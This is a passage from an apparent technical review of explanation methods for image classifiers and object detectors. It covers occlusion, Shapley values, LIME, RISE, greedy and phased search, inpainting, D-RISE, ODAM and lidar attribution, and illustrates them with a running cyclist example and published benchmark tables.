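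HiLRP breaks attention and patch merging into four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two computed quantities, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements of the data. Each kind has a rule that conserves relevance, apart from the effect of biases and stabilising terms. If every step preserves the total, the whole chain does too, so the same rules cover any architecture built from these operations. For a new model, someone only has to label the parts by kind, not derive new rules. The calculation needs one forward and one backward pass.

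Nishankar and colleagues chose the CP-LRP rule for attention over the AttnLRP rule. In their tests, AttnLRP retained 0.29 of the relevance and CP-LRP 0.82, where 1.0 would be perfect. But AttnLRP located objects better on a standard vision transformer, and it also did slightly better in the patch-replacement test by Achtibat and colleagues. A user who wants to know where the strongest evidence lies may reasonably prefer AttnLRP, but anyone reporting what share of the score came from the wheel needs CP-LRP, because it retains more of the relevance.

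On EfficientViT, the brightest point of HiLRP's map lay on the object in 97 per cent of cases, against 55 per cent for competing methods. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nishankar and colleagues also found that drawing the same blob in the middle of every picture gets a near-perfect score when the objects are large and centred. Stronger evidence for HiLRP is that its relevance neither vanished nor exploded on the architectures with windowed or linear attention.

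*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that a deep learning library records whenever it runs a model, so the method works without identifying the architecture. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing rules for transformers don't attribute relevance to the position codes of the patch tokens. HiLRP's four kinds of operation don't cover some normalisation and gating layers in MobileViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention. Models that pass information between patches by recurrence instead of attention would need a fifth rule.

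## How can it be computed by changing the image?

Gradients and relevance rules require access to the network's internals, but someone who can only submit images and read the model's scores can still cover part of a photograph and see how the score changes. This works for any architecture. The drawbacks are that one heatmap can take thousands of model runs and that something has to fill the covered area.

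### Covering one part at a time

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The attribution at position p is the drop in the class score S from covering it:

M(p) = S(x) − S(x with the square at p)

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the label stayed the same for most positions of the square but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face. A strong response inside the network does not guarantee a large effect on the output. In a photograph of a car, for example, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the probability fell most when the square covered the wheel.

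Covering a region can also raise the score. Selvaraju and colleagues found such regions for the class "tiger cat" and suggest that these regions may contain evidence for a competing class. They tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35, mainly because the resulting map looked both sharp and smooth. The size of the square also changes what the map measures. A small square leaves most of a wheel visible, while a large one may cover both the wheel and the rider.

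The model runs once for each position of the covering square and once for the uncovered image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, moved a 64-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels over images of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 positions and therefore 442 runs per image.

### When the losses do not add up

Suppose a model's cyclist score is 0 for an empty image. Wheels add 2, the frame adds 1 and the road adds 1. Wheels and a rider together add 3 more, so an image with all four scores 7.

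Removing the wheels lowers the score by the 2 points they add on their own and the 3 they share with the rider, so their attribution is 5. Removing the rider also lowers the score by the shared 3 points, so the rider's attribution is 3. The frame and the road get 1 each. These attributions sum to 10, although the score is only 7, because the shared points are counted twice.

Redundant parts cause the opposite error, as in the earlier pooling example. If either of two wheels is enough, covering just one doesn't change the score, so both get zero, even though covering both would lower the score by 5 points in this example.

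### Shapley values

Testing combinations of parts avoids both errors. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average the effect of a part over all the combinations it could join. Write v(T) for the score when only the parts in set T are visible, and n for the number of parts. The Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where the sum covers every set T that leaves out part i. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gives an equivalent recipe, which is the averaging over orders from the earlier wheel-and-rider example, extended to any number of parts.

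The cyclist's four parts can be added in 24 orders. The wheels get the shared 3 points in the half where the rider is added first, and the rider gets them in the other half. On average, the wheels therefore get 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 points, the rider gets 1.5, and the frame and road get 1 each, which adds up to 7. Two interchangeable wheels would split their points equally, because each is added before the other in half the orders.

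Integrated gradients from zero give the same four numbers if the shared points grow as 3 × wheels × rider. When all the parts fade in together from 0 to 1, the gradient at point α is 2 + 3α for the wheels, which averages 3.5, and 3α for the rider, which averages 1.5.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three requirements. The attributions plus a constant for the empty image must sum to the model's output. A missing part must receive zero attribution. If the model changes so that a part has at least as large an effect as before in every combination of parts, its attribution must not fall. This result assumes a given way of dividing the image and removing its parts, so it does not determine which baseline to use.

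Computing exact values for n parts takes 2ⁿ runs of the model. That is 16 runs for the cyclist's four parts, but about 10¹⁵ for an image with 50 segments. A random sample of orders gives an estimate with far fewer runs. Each order of 50 segments takes about 50 runs, so 100 orders take about 5,000.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the scores of a sample of altered images. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They then grey out random sets of superpixels and run the model on each result. A list z of ones and zeros records which superpixels remain visible. Finally, they look for weights w that make the sum

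g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

match the model's outputs f(z) as closely as possible. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²)

D(z) is the distance between the altered image and the original, and σ controls how quickly an altered image's influence falls as that distance grows. The weight wᵢ is the attribution of superpixel i. Ribeiro and colleagues keep only the most useful superpixels, ten in their image examples, so that a person can understand the result.

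Agarwal and Nguyen's *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the software's defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images. In 2016, explaining one output of Google's Inception network took around 10 minutes. In Lindl, Chaves and Garreau's *Inpainting Insights* (2026), it took 4.4 seconds for a later Inception network on a current graphics card.

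The choice of σ affects the answer whenever parts interact. Suppose LIME is fitted to all 16 versions of the cyclist image, and each removed part halves an image's weight in the fit. The best-fitting sum gives 4 to the wheels, 2 to the rider and 1 each to the frame and road. If all 16 images count equally, the wheels get 3.5, as with Shapley values. If almost all the weight goes to images with one part missing, the wheels get nearly 5, as with occlusion. Such a local fit also repeats occlusion's other failure, giving almost no credit to two interchangeable wheels.

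Lundberg and Lee replace this hand-picked weighting with one that recovers Shapley values. In their method, Kernel SHAP, an image with k of its n parts visible has the weight

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of n. With four parts, the weight is 1/4 when one or three are visible and 1/8 when two are. It is infinite for the empty and the complete image, which forces the fit to be exact for both. In tests on decision trees, *An unexpected unity* found that a regression of this kind gave much more accurate estimates than sampling orders.

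The superpixels limit what any of these fits can find. If one superpixel contains both the wheel and a piece of the road, more runs won't separate them. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) treats segmentation as a step that needs its own evaluation, because the regression uses only the segments, not the image. Some cues don't belong to any segment. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a behaviour that no list of visible and hidden superpixels can explain. They also warn that a sum may fit badly if the model is strongly non-linear even near the photograph, and they recommend reporting how well it fits.

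### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) needs neither superpixels nor a regression. Petsiuk and colleagues darken random areas of the image and give each pixel the average output of the model over the images in which that pixel stayed visible. With N random masks mᵢ, whose values run from 0 for black to 1 for fully visible, the attribution of pixel p is

M(p) = 1/(N × E[m]) × Σᵢ f(x ⊙ mᵢ) mᵢ(p)

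Here ⊙ multiplies every pixel by its mask value, and E[m] is the average mask value, 0.5 in their experiments. To make each mask, they start from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, keep each cell with probability 0.5, enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, and cut out a 224 by 224 square at a random offset. Switching off individual pixels instead would produce noise that can itself change the output, and there would be far too many possible masks. They used 4,000 masks for the VGG-16 network and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and some of the maps were still noisy, especially for objects of varying sizes.

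For one photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also predicted "cow". The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

The numbers in a RISE map are averages, not contributions. If each part of the cyclist image is visible half the time, the four methods give:

| Method | Wheels | Rider | Frame | Road | Sum |
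| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing one part | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Shapley values | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| LIME, weight halved per removed part | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| RISE | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 14.5 |

RISE would give a patch of sky with no effect on the score a value of 2.75, the average score over all the masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) likewise describes the RISE value as the mean prediction when a pixel is included. Only the differences between values in a map are informative, so a colour scale that starts at zero makes irrelevant regions look important.

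### Searching for a small set of regions that is enough

LIME and RISE choose their altered images at random, whereas a search uses the scores so far to decide what to try next. Its aim is a small set of regions that preserves the recognition when everything else is hidden. A common measure of a set T is

F(T) = f(only T visible) + 1 − f(T removed)

where f is the probability of the class. The two terms cover for each other. The rider alone scores nothing for "cyclist", but removing the rider costs 3 points. With two interchangeable wheels, removing one costs nothing, but one wheel alone earns as much as both.

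Greedy search starts with the region that scores best, then repeatedly adds whichever region raises F most. At every step it tests every remaining region, with two model runs per test. Ranking all n regions takes 2 × (n + (n − 1) + … + 1) = n(n + 1) runs, which is 10,100 for 100 regions.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, reduce the number of tests. Their algorithm works in phases:

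1. It tests all the remaining regions once and accepts the best. The gain from this region becomes the yardstick for the phase.
2. Regions whose gain is a large enough fraction of the yardstick become candidates. The algorithm discards regions with a very small gain and leaves the rest for the next phase.
3. It retests only the leading candidates, in a window of 16 or 32 regions, and accepts them one by one or postpones them.
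4. When the gains fall too far below the yardstick, a new phase begins.

If the number of phases stays fixed, the computation grows in proportion to n instead of n². The proof assumes that a few groups of regions supply most of the score, and that once one region from a group has been chosen, others from the same group add little. This is reasonable when, for example, the segmentation has cut a wheel into five pieces. The proof also assumes that adding a region never lowers F, which may not hold when part of the image is evidence against the label.

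An earlier version, *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025), focused on object-level tasks such as detection. The 2026 paper adds classifiers and compares the methods by insertion score, which is the model's average output as regions are restored in ranked order. In the table, CLIP is a model that matches images with text. Grounding DINO and Florence-2 can detect objects named in a text prompt, and their rows show results for photographs from COCO.

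| Model and regions requested | Greedy: runs | PhaseWin: runs | Greedy: insertion | PhaseWin: insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 50 | 1,736 | 872 | 0.824 | 0.799 |
| CLIP RN101, 50 | 1,737 | 951 | 0.653 | 0.598 |
| ResNet-101, 50 | 1,744 | 908 | 0.793 | 0.767 |
| Grounding DINO, 50 | 2,549 | 537 | 0.520 | 0.479 |
| Grounding DINO, 100 | 10,100 | 2,853 | 0.546 | 0.514 |
| Florence-2, 50 | 2,548 | 2,184 | 0.768 | 0.762 |

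Compared with greedy search, PhaseWin reduces computation by a large amount for Grounding DINO, by about half for the classifiers, and only slightly for Florence-2. In about 13 per cent of the classification images, a region's early score poorly predicted its later contribution, and PhaseWin's ranking differed noticeably from the greedy one. With those images excluded, the two methods' faithfulness differed by no more than 2 per cent.

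RISE, with 5,000 runs, scored 0.636 on CLIP ViT-L/14, and its detector version, D-RISE, scored 0.441 on Grounding DINO. The comparison is biased towards the searches, because they choose regions by how much of the output those regions recover, which is also what the insertion score measures. Comparing PhaseWin with greedy search is fairer, since both optimise the same F.

Greedy search also never removes a region it has added, so its first ten regions may not be the best set of ten. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced TRACE, which searches directly for a set of a fixed size. It draws many random sets, keeps the best and makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round. Starting greedy search from the resulting set raised the insertion score on CLIP ViT-L/14 from 0.843 to 0.868 and took fewer model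 runs in total. On ResNet-101 the score rose only from 0.841 to 0.848. The user has to choose the size of the set in advance, and the result varies somewhat when the search is repeated.

A small set of parts that is enough for the label may leave out others that the model uses. If either wheel is enough, the smallest set contains only one, chosen arbitrarily.

### Are the altered images a fair test?

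A photograph with a grey square over the wheel is unlike anything in a normal training set. If the score drops, the cause may be the missing wheel or the square's sharp edges. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a model can label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a "balloon". This problem probably affects searches more than random sampling, because searches pick the highest-scoring images out of thousands of unnatural ones.

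Filling a part with a flat colour can also fail to hide it. A grey patch in the shape of a wheel still shows that a wheel was there, and a grey fill barely changes a grey object. Lindl and colleagues tried eight rules for choosing the fill colour in LIME on a photograph of the class "band-aid", and none ranked the superpixel with the plaster first.

Inpainting fills the removed part of an image with plausible background from a generative model. Agarwal and Nguyen proposed this for LIME in 2019, using the DeepFill inpainter. Lindl and colleagues replaced DeepFill with the newer LaMa and called the result LILI. They measured realism by the distance between real and altered images in the features of a classification network, where lower is better. LaMa scored 6.7, flat colour 30.5 and DeepFill 56.5, so inpainting isn't always more realistic than flat colour.

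LaMa can also paint a removed object back in. In one image, the superpixels left thin edges of three rose hips uncovered, and LaMa used them to restore the rose hips. Widening the mask by a few pixels solved this. An inpainter may likewise add new wheels to a bicycle frame with a rider on it, and the score would then hardly drop, however much the model relies on wheels. Inpainting therefore measures what the wheels add to what the rest of the photograph already suggests. This is a reasonable thing to measure, and close to Lundberg and Lee's definition of a missing part, which averages over the values that the part could take, given the visible parts. However, it doesn't show how the score changes when the bicycle has no wheels.

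The better images have improved the heatmaps only modestly so far. Lindl and colleagues cropped 100 photographs to the regions each method ranked highest, then scored the crops, giving lower (better) scores to small crops the model still recognised. LILI averaged −1.82 at its best setting, compared with −1.63 for ordinary LIME. This difference is small compared with the variation between photographs, as the middle half of LILI's results spanned more than one point. LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation, nearly three times as long as LIME, and its rankings were slightly less consistent when the calculation was repeated (0.85 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

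### Counterfactual images

Generative models can also add or change things. For a counterfactual explanation, the altered image x′ should stay as close to the photograph as possible:

minimise d(x, x′) such that the model labels x′ "pedestrian"

Without further limits, the change found is usually faint noise that alters the label but means nothing to a person. Recent methods such as *MaskDiME* (2026) therefore make the change with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The result might show the same person on foot instead of on a bicycle. A counterfactual can also show a cue that belongs to no region, for example by turning a sepia photograph into a colour one. But the diffusion model may change several things at once, such as the bicycle and the person's posture, and a single image pair can't show which of them mattered.

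### Removing seals from drone photographs

*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to a detector of harbour seals. The researchers fine-tuned YOLOv9, a convolutional detector, on 1,897 drone images from Glacier Bay in Alaska. The detector found at least one seal with a confidence of 0.40 or more in 44 of 76 test images. A segmentation model traced these seals, and the image generator Stable Diffusion edited the photographs.

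When ice or water replaced the seals, all detections disappeared in 36 of the 44 images. Average confidence fell from 0.696 to 0.108, apparently with vanished detections counted as zero. In some images, removing one seal raised the confidence for its neighbour, so the detector's confidence in one seal can depend on others nearby. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (2026) also illustrates this interaction.

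The researchers also pasted the original seals onto 15 new backgrounds, including offices and cities. The model no longer detected the seals in only 42 of the 660 composites (6.4 per cent), but this rose to 31.8 per cent on beaches. The model also mislabelled clouds or studio equipment in some backgrounds as seals.

Attempts to replace seals with boats produced a convincing boat in only 20 images, and the detector still reported a seal in ten of them. This complicates the conclusion by Aghakishiyeva and colleagues that the detector relies on the shape of the seal. Removing a seal removes its outline, colour and texture together, so the removals show that the detector needs some feature of the animal but don't show which one. The boats suggest that a dark, elongated object may sometimes be enough. Gaps in the training data are one possible cause of these errors. *Det-LIME* (2026), which adapts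 LIME to marine-mammal detectors, describes a harbour-seal dataset whose creators discarded every photograph without a seal on floating ice. Such data may contain few examples of other objects that a detector should learn to reject.

The edits are not fully reliable. Of two similar-looking replacements, one led to no detection and the other to a detection with a confidence of 0.45. The edits are also slow to generate. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite five days on one graphics processor for 50,000 Stable Diffusion images, or about 8.6 seconds each. At that speed, the 1,000 altered images for a single LIME explanation would take more than two hours. The researchers recommend such edits for validating a model and investigating its failures, not for routine use.

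## How is a single detection explained?

A heatmap for one detection has to separate it from the other detections in the same photograph, which the classifier methods do not do.

Suppose two cyclists ride side by side and a feature map for spokes has the value 4 at both. The score of the left-hand detection has a gradient of 0.8 at the left cyclist's position and 0 at the right one's. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to get 0.4 and multiplies the feature map by that average at every position. The resulting heatmap has the value 1.6 at both cyclists, and the heatmap for the right-hand detection looks the same.

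Methods that alter the image face a different difficulty because they compare a score before and after the change, but a detector returns a new list of boxes each time. The original box may have moved, shrunk, changed class or vanished, so the method needs a rule for deciding which new box, if any, corresponds to it. Gu and colleagues also point out that a detector's output couples class, position, confidence and the later clean-up, so these are hard to study separately.

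### D-RISE

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, supplied such a rule and called the method D-RISE. It reuses the random masks of RISE but replaces the class probability with a measure of similarity between detections. The steps are:

1. Choose a target t, which consists of a box and a class.
2. Make 5,000 random masks, usually from a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each of which stays visible with probability 0.5.
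3. Run the detector on each masked image and collect the boxes it proposes.
4. Compute the similarity of every proposed box j to the target, and keep the highest value as the weight of that mask.
5. Add up the masks, each multiplied by its weight.

The similarity is a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

s(t, j) = IoU(box t, box j) × cos(P_t, P_j) × O_j

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The second factor is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of class probabilities, where the target's list has a 1 for its own class and 0 elsewhere. O_j is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any class. D-RISE leaves this factor out for detectors that don't produce it.

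For example, the target might be a box of 100 by 100 pixels with the class "cyclist". Under one mask, the detector proposes a box of the same size 20 pixels further right. The two boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the proposal has probabilities of 0.8 for cyclist and 0.2 for pedestrian, the cosine is 0.97. With O_j at 0.9, the similarity is 0.58. A perfect detection of the neighbouring cyclist might have an IoU of 0.05 with the target, and so a similarity of at most 0.05. The mask gets the weight 0.58, the higher of the two similarities.

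Because D-RISE multiplies three factors to get its score, a region can matter for more than one reason. Covering the front wheel might leave the predicted class unchanged but pull the edge of the box inwards, which would lower the score. The single heatmap doesn't show which of the three factors fell.

On a V100 graphics processor, processing 5,000 masks took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. The same runs can be used to explain every detection in an image.

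Petsiuk and colleagues tested the method on all of YOLOv3's detections in the COCO validation images. For comparison, they applied two methods designed for classifiers to the class probability of each detection.

| Method | Brightest point in the box | Brightest point on the object | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 73.0% | 52.0% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
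| Grad-CAM | 52.3% | 42.1% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 96.6% | 84.6% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

The deletion and insertion tests again remove or restore pixels in ranked order, but here they track similarity to the original detection. This favours D-RISE because it builds its heatmap from that same similarity, but it still barely beat the plain gradient on deletion. The two columns on the brightest point rely on the assumption that the evidence lies on the object.

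### Evidence outside the box

D-RISE highlighted ski poles for detections of skis, and a tap outside the box for a sink. Petsiuk and colleagues then aligned and averaged the heatmaps for each class. The average for "sink" was bright above the box, and they realised only afterwards that the COCO labels don't count the tap as part of the sink. For "person", the upper body mattered most, while for "giraffe" the heatmap covered the whole animal.

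To check such findings against a known cause, they planted a shortcut by putting a coloured dot at a top corner of every box that contained a fire hydrant or a stop sign, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. On ordinary test images, average precision for the two classes fell by 11 and 13 per cent of its earlier value. A dot on empty background could now make the detector report a fire hydrant, and the heatmap for that detection highlighted the dot. Moving the dot inside the true box made the predicted box narrower, so the detector had also learned to use the dot to position the box. These selected examples do not show how often D-RISE finds a planted cue, but they are better evidence of faithfulness than a heatmap with a bright point on the object.

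### Many objects of the same class

In *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) compared LIME, RISE, D-RISE and a new variant, D-MFPP, on two industrial tasks. The dataset for the first task has 96 images of a person working beside a robot arm, with at most one person and one gripper per image. They compared the methods on the 18 test images. The dataset for the second has seven images of a battery kit that contains several identical batteries. They explained detections in all seven, including images the detector had been trained on.

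Andres and colleagues used the YOLOv8 detector, whose standard software returns only the most probable class for each box. They therefore dropped the class factor and multiplied IoU by confidence.

They also changed the deletion test. The ordinary version measures the highest confidence for the class anywhere in the image, so if removing the heatmap's top pixels hides one battery completely, another battery keeps the score high. Their version, D-Deletion, counts only boxes that overlap the target by more than a set amount. Lower values are better.

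| Method | Person and gripper | Battery kit, all classes | Individual batteries | Brightest point in the box, individual batteries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.048 | 0.084 | 0.281 | 32% |
| RISE | 0.065 | 0.147 | 0.436 | 1% |
| D-RISE | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 100% |

LIME, RISE and D-RISE perform similarly when there is one object per class, though LIME placed its brightest point in the box more often than D-RISE did. With many batteries, LIME and RISE give one heatmap for the whole class, and D-RISE performs much better.

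D-MFPP keeps the similarity score but masks superpixels of several sizes instead of grid cells. Andres and colleagues recommend it when there is time for only a few masks. For the person and gripper, D-MFPP scored 0.051 with 500 masks and D-RISE scored 0.070, where lower is better. D-RISE did better with 1,000 masks (0.052 against 0.068) and with 10,000 (0.039 against 0.047). D-MFPP's score got worse when the number of masks doubled from 500, which suggests that chance has a large effect on results from so few images. For D-RISE with 5,000 masks on the battery kit, Andres and colleagues report 0.034 in one comparison and 0.043 in another. That difference is as large as most of the gaps between D-RISE and D-MFPP, so the data don't show which method is better.

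They also tried hiding parts of the image with a sliding square of 32 or 64 pixels. This explained detections of the small gripper but not of people, because the square hid too little of each person.

### Gradients for one detection

Gradients can separate neighbouring objects if the method doesn't average them away. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, replace Grad-CAM's single weight per feature map with a weight at each position:

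H(p) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ(p) fₖ(p))

Here wₖ(p) is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to feature map k at position p, smoothed slightly over neighbouring positions. In the two-cyclist example, without smoothing, the left cyclist gets 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the right one gets 0.

The chosen output can be any number the detector computes, so ODAM gives separate heatmaps for the class score and for each of the four numbers that define the box. In the examples that Zhao and Chan examined, the class score depended mostly on the centre of the object, while the box depended mostly on its outer parts. In FCOS, the convolutional detector they used most, the four numbers are distances from a central point to the edges of the box, so a region with a positive attribution pushes an edge outwards. Like Grad-CAM, ODAM discards negative values, so the heatmap omits anything that pulled the edge inwards.

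One ODAM heatmap took about 2 milliseconds, while D-RISE took roughly three minutes with 5,000 masks on the same detector. D-RISE's three minutes cover every detection in the image, so the gap is smaller for a crowded image, but 50 ODAM heatmaps would still take only a tenth of a second. Like other gradient methods, ODAM needs access to the network's internals.

| Test on COCO with FCOS | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM |
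| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 92.8 | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 36.8 | 43.4 | 50.3 |
| Brightest point on the object | 22.5% | 68.0% | 82.6% |
| Share of the attribution on objects that falls on the wrong ones | 72.7% | 66.3% | 19.5% |

In CrowdHuman, a collection of crowd photographs whose only class is "person", the brightest point on D-RISE's map fell in the right box 1.5 per cent of the time, against 95.5 per cent for ODAM. Zhao and Chan attribute this to the similarity score, since agreement on the class carries little information when there is only one class.

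In crowds, some attribution still falls on neighbours. Zhao and Chan therefore trained detectors with a penalty that pushes the heatmaps of different people apart. Their clean-up step then keeps two heavily overlapping boxes if their heatmaps differ. With FCOS, this raised the share of people found from 93.2 to 95.5 per cent. But the same training made the heatmaps slightly less faithful, with insertion falling from 50.3 to 46.7 on COCO. Zhao and Chan see this as a trade-off, because a heatmap confined to one person leaves out the context.

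The choice of gradient method also matters. *On Thin Ice* (2025) applied LayerCAM and HiResCAM, two other relatives of Grad-CAM, to a Faster R-CNN detector of harbour seals. The brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the bounding box for 125 of 132 seals with LayerCAM, but for only 92 with HiResCAM.

### Misplaced, false and missed objects

When a detector misplaces a box, D-RISE can produce one heatmap for the box it drew and another for the box it should have drawn. Subtracting one heatmap from the other shows which regions supported the error. In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, an umbrella's handle had stretched the box. The same comparison works when the class is wrong. In another photograph, the surroundings of a television had led to the label "microwave".

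A false detection has no correct box to compare it with, but its output can still be explained. *Det-LIME* associated false penguin detections with albatrosses in the same image and with boundaries, such as the edge of the frame or a change from rock to grass.

A missed object is harder to explain, because there may be no output from which to start a gradient. D-RISE avoids this problem by accepting any box as its target, including one drawn by a person. For a backpack that the detector had missed, the heatmap highlighted the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had recognised the straps and that the failure came later, perhaps when the clean-up deleted the box. A heatmap with no clear region would suggest that the network had never learned the necessary features. This diagnosis requires access to the detector's low-confidence boxes. If the software returns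 only boxes above a confidence threshold, it may return none similar to the target for most masked images, and the heatmap would then be empty whether or not the network had learned the features.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, turn the question round and ask which parts of the image would have to remain for the detector to find the object. Their method is a greedy search like those described earlier, with the class probability replaced by

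f = max over all boxes j of IoU(target, box j) × confidence of box j in the target class

The maximum includes boxes with very low confidence, so the search has something to improve from the start. Chen and colleagues tested it on Grounding DINO with three missed and three misclassified objects per COCO class. An explanation counted as successful if revealing a limited area of the image, in ranked order, produced a correct detection above the usual threshold.

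| Method | Missed objects recovered | Misclassified objects recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ODAM | 13.8% | 33.0% |
| D-RISE | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| Visual Precision Search | 41.3% | 69.7% |

A recovered object shows that the photograph contained the necessary evidence and that something else in it interfered. In one image, a similar object nearby seems to have made the detector miss a bear, and in another a corkboard apparently caused the miss. As with other searches, though, some recoveries may be due more to an unnatural crop than to the removal of a real distraction. For the other 59 per cent of missed objects, the search found no set of regions that led to a recovery, though one may still exist.

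### Models that find objects from text

Grounding DINO mixes the words of its prompt with the image inside the network, and ODAM no longer leads on this model. On correct COCO detections, ODAM's insertion score was 0.310, against 0.441 for D-RISE and 0.546 for Visual Precision Search. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gradient reflects both the text and the image, which makes it a poorer guide to the image alone. Searching avoids this problem but needs many model runs, a number that PhaseWin later reduced.

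Florence-2 poses another problem because it outputs its boxes as text, without confidence scores. The search can then use only the IoU, which shows whether a box has moved but not whether the model's confidence has fallen. Models that describe an image in whole sentences do not even have a single output to explain, because, as Gu and colleagues note, each word of a caption may depend on a different part of the image.

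### Lidar detectors

Many driving systems also use lidar, a laser scanner that records the surroundings as a cloud of 3D points. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) adapts D-RISE to lidar by dividing space into small cubes and deleting the points in randomly chosen cubes. A car 10 metres away fills about four times as many cubes as one 50 metres away. Deleting the same share everywhere would wipe out the distant car and hardly affect the near one, so the method keeps a larger share of the distant cubes. Its similarity score compares position, rotation and size separately, because IoU alone misses small changes in a 3D box.

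Gradient methods need a different adaptation. *XC* (2022) warns that the altered inputs used by integrated gradients may not be meaningful for a point cloud, where the number and positions of points vary. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) spreads an object's points from one corner of its surroundings to their real positions in 25 steps. In the early steps, a car is squeezed into that corner, which no scanner would record, so these inputs may not be meaningful either.

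When the results for cars 5 to 8 metres ahead were added up over thousands of scans, most positive attribution lay along the edges. The PointPillars detector relied most on the left corner, and the SECOND detector on an L-shaped strip along two sides. These totals depend on how many points there are as well as how much each one matters, and a scanner mostly hits the outside of a car.

In *FFAM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged over individual points instead and also found that SECOND relies on the four corners of a car for its position, length, width and class. Points on the roof mattered most for its height. The detector recognised pedestrians mainly by the head and shoulders, and cyclists by the head and back, so the rider may matter more than the wheels in lidar data.

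When a vehicle has both a camera and a lidar, an explanation can also show which sensor detected the object. Cao, Jaber and Yuan (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, labelled 0.4 million objects from three driving datasets by whether the camera, the lidar or both detected them. The camera alone detected 16.8 per cent of traffic cones, nearly six times the share for trucks. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 metres, a range where designers usually rely on the lidar. Cao and colleagues computed Shapley values separately for each distance zone because averaging over all distances had hidden such patterns.

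### From detections to a planned path

Some current driving models plan a path directly from camera images, without producing a list of detections that could be explained one by one. *TuringPAI* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes a model that takes four successive frames from seven cameras and plans the next six seconds as 72 points. XPeng applied integrated gradients to the planned path and drew the attributions over all seven camera views.

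During a daytime left turn, the heatmaps highlighted the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. At night, they highlighted the traffic light and the rear wheel or tail lights of the vehicle in front. XPeng compared two versions of the model, one of which passes far fewer visual tokens to its language model. The heatmaps for both versions highlighted broadly similar objects, but those for the compressed version tended to show less attribution on sky, buildings and plants.

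XPeng calls this analysis qualitative, and it covers only a handful of scenes. The heatmaps show only the last of the four frames, so they leave out any evidence in the earlier ones, such as the cyclist's speed. A path is also a less definite target than a box, because integrated gradients explain one number at a time, and the car's sideways position after two seconds may depend on different pixels than its speed does. A heatmap that highlights the cyclist therefore doesn't show whether the model steered around the cyclist or slowed down. Removing the cyclist from all four frames and planning the path again would be a more direct test.

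## Which features, and not only which places, drive the recognition?

A heatmap doesn't show whether a model recognised a wheel by its outline, its spokes or its black tyre, yet relying on each would lead to different mistakes. A model that relies on the outline may mistake a round road sign for a wheel, while one that relies on spokes may miss a racing bicycle's solid disc wheels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heatmap was brightest on the head, around the black eye and a red stripe, but it didn't show whether their colour or shape mattered.

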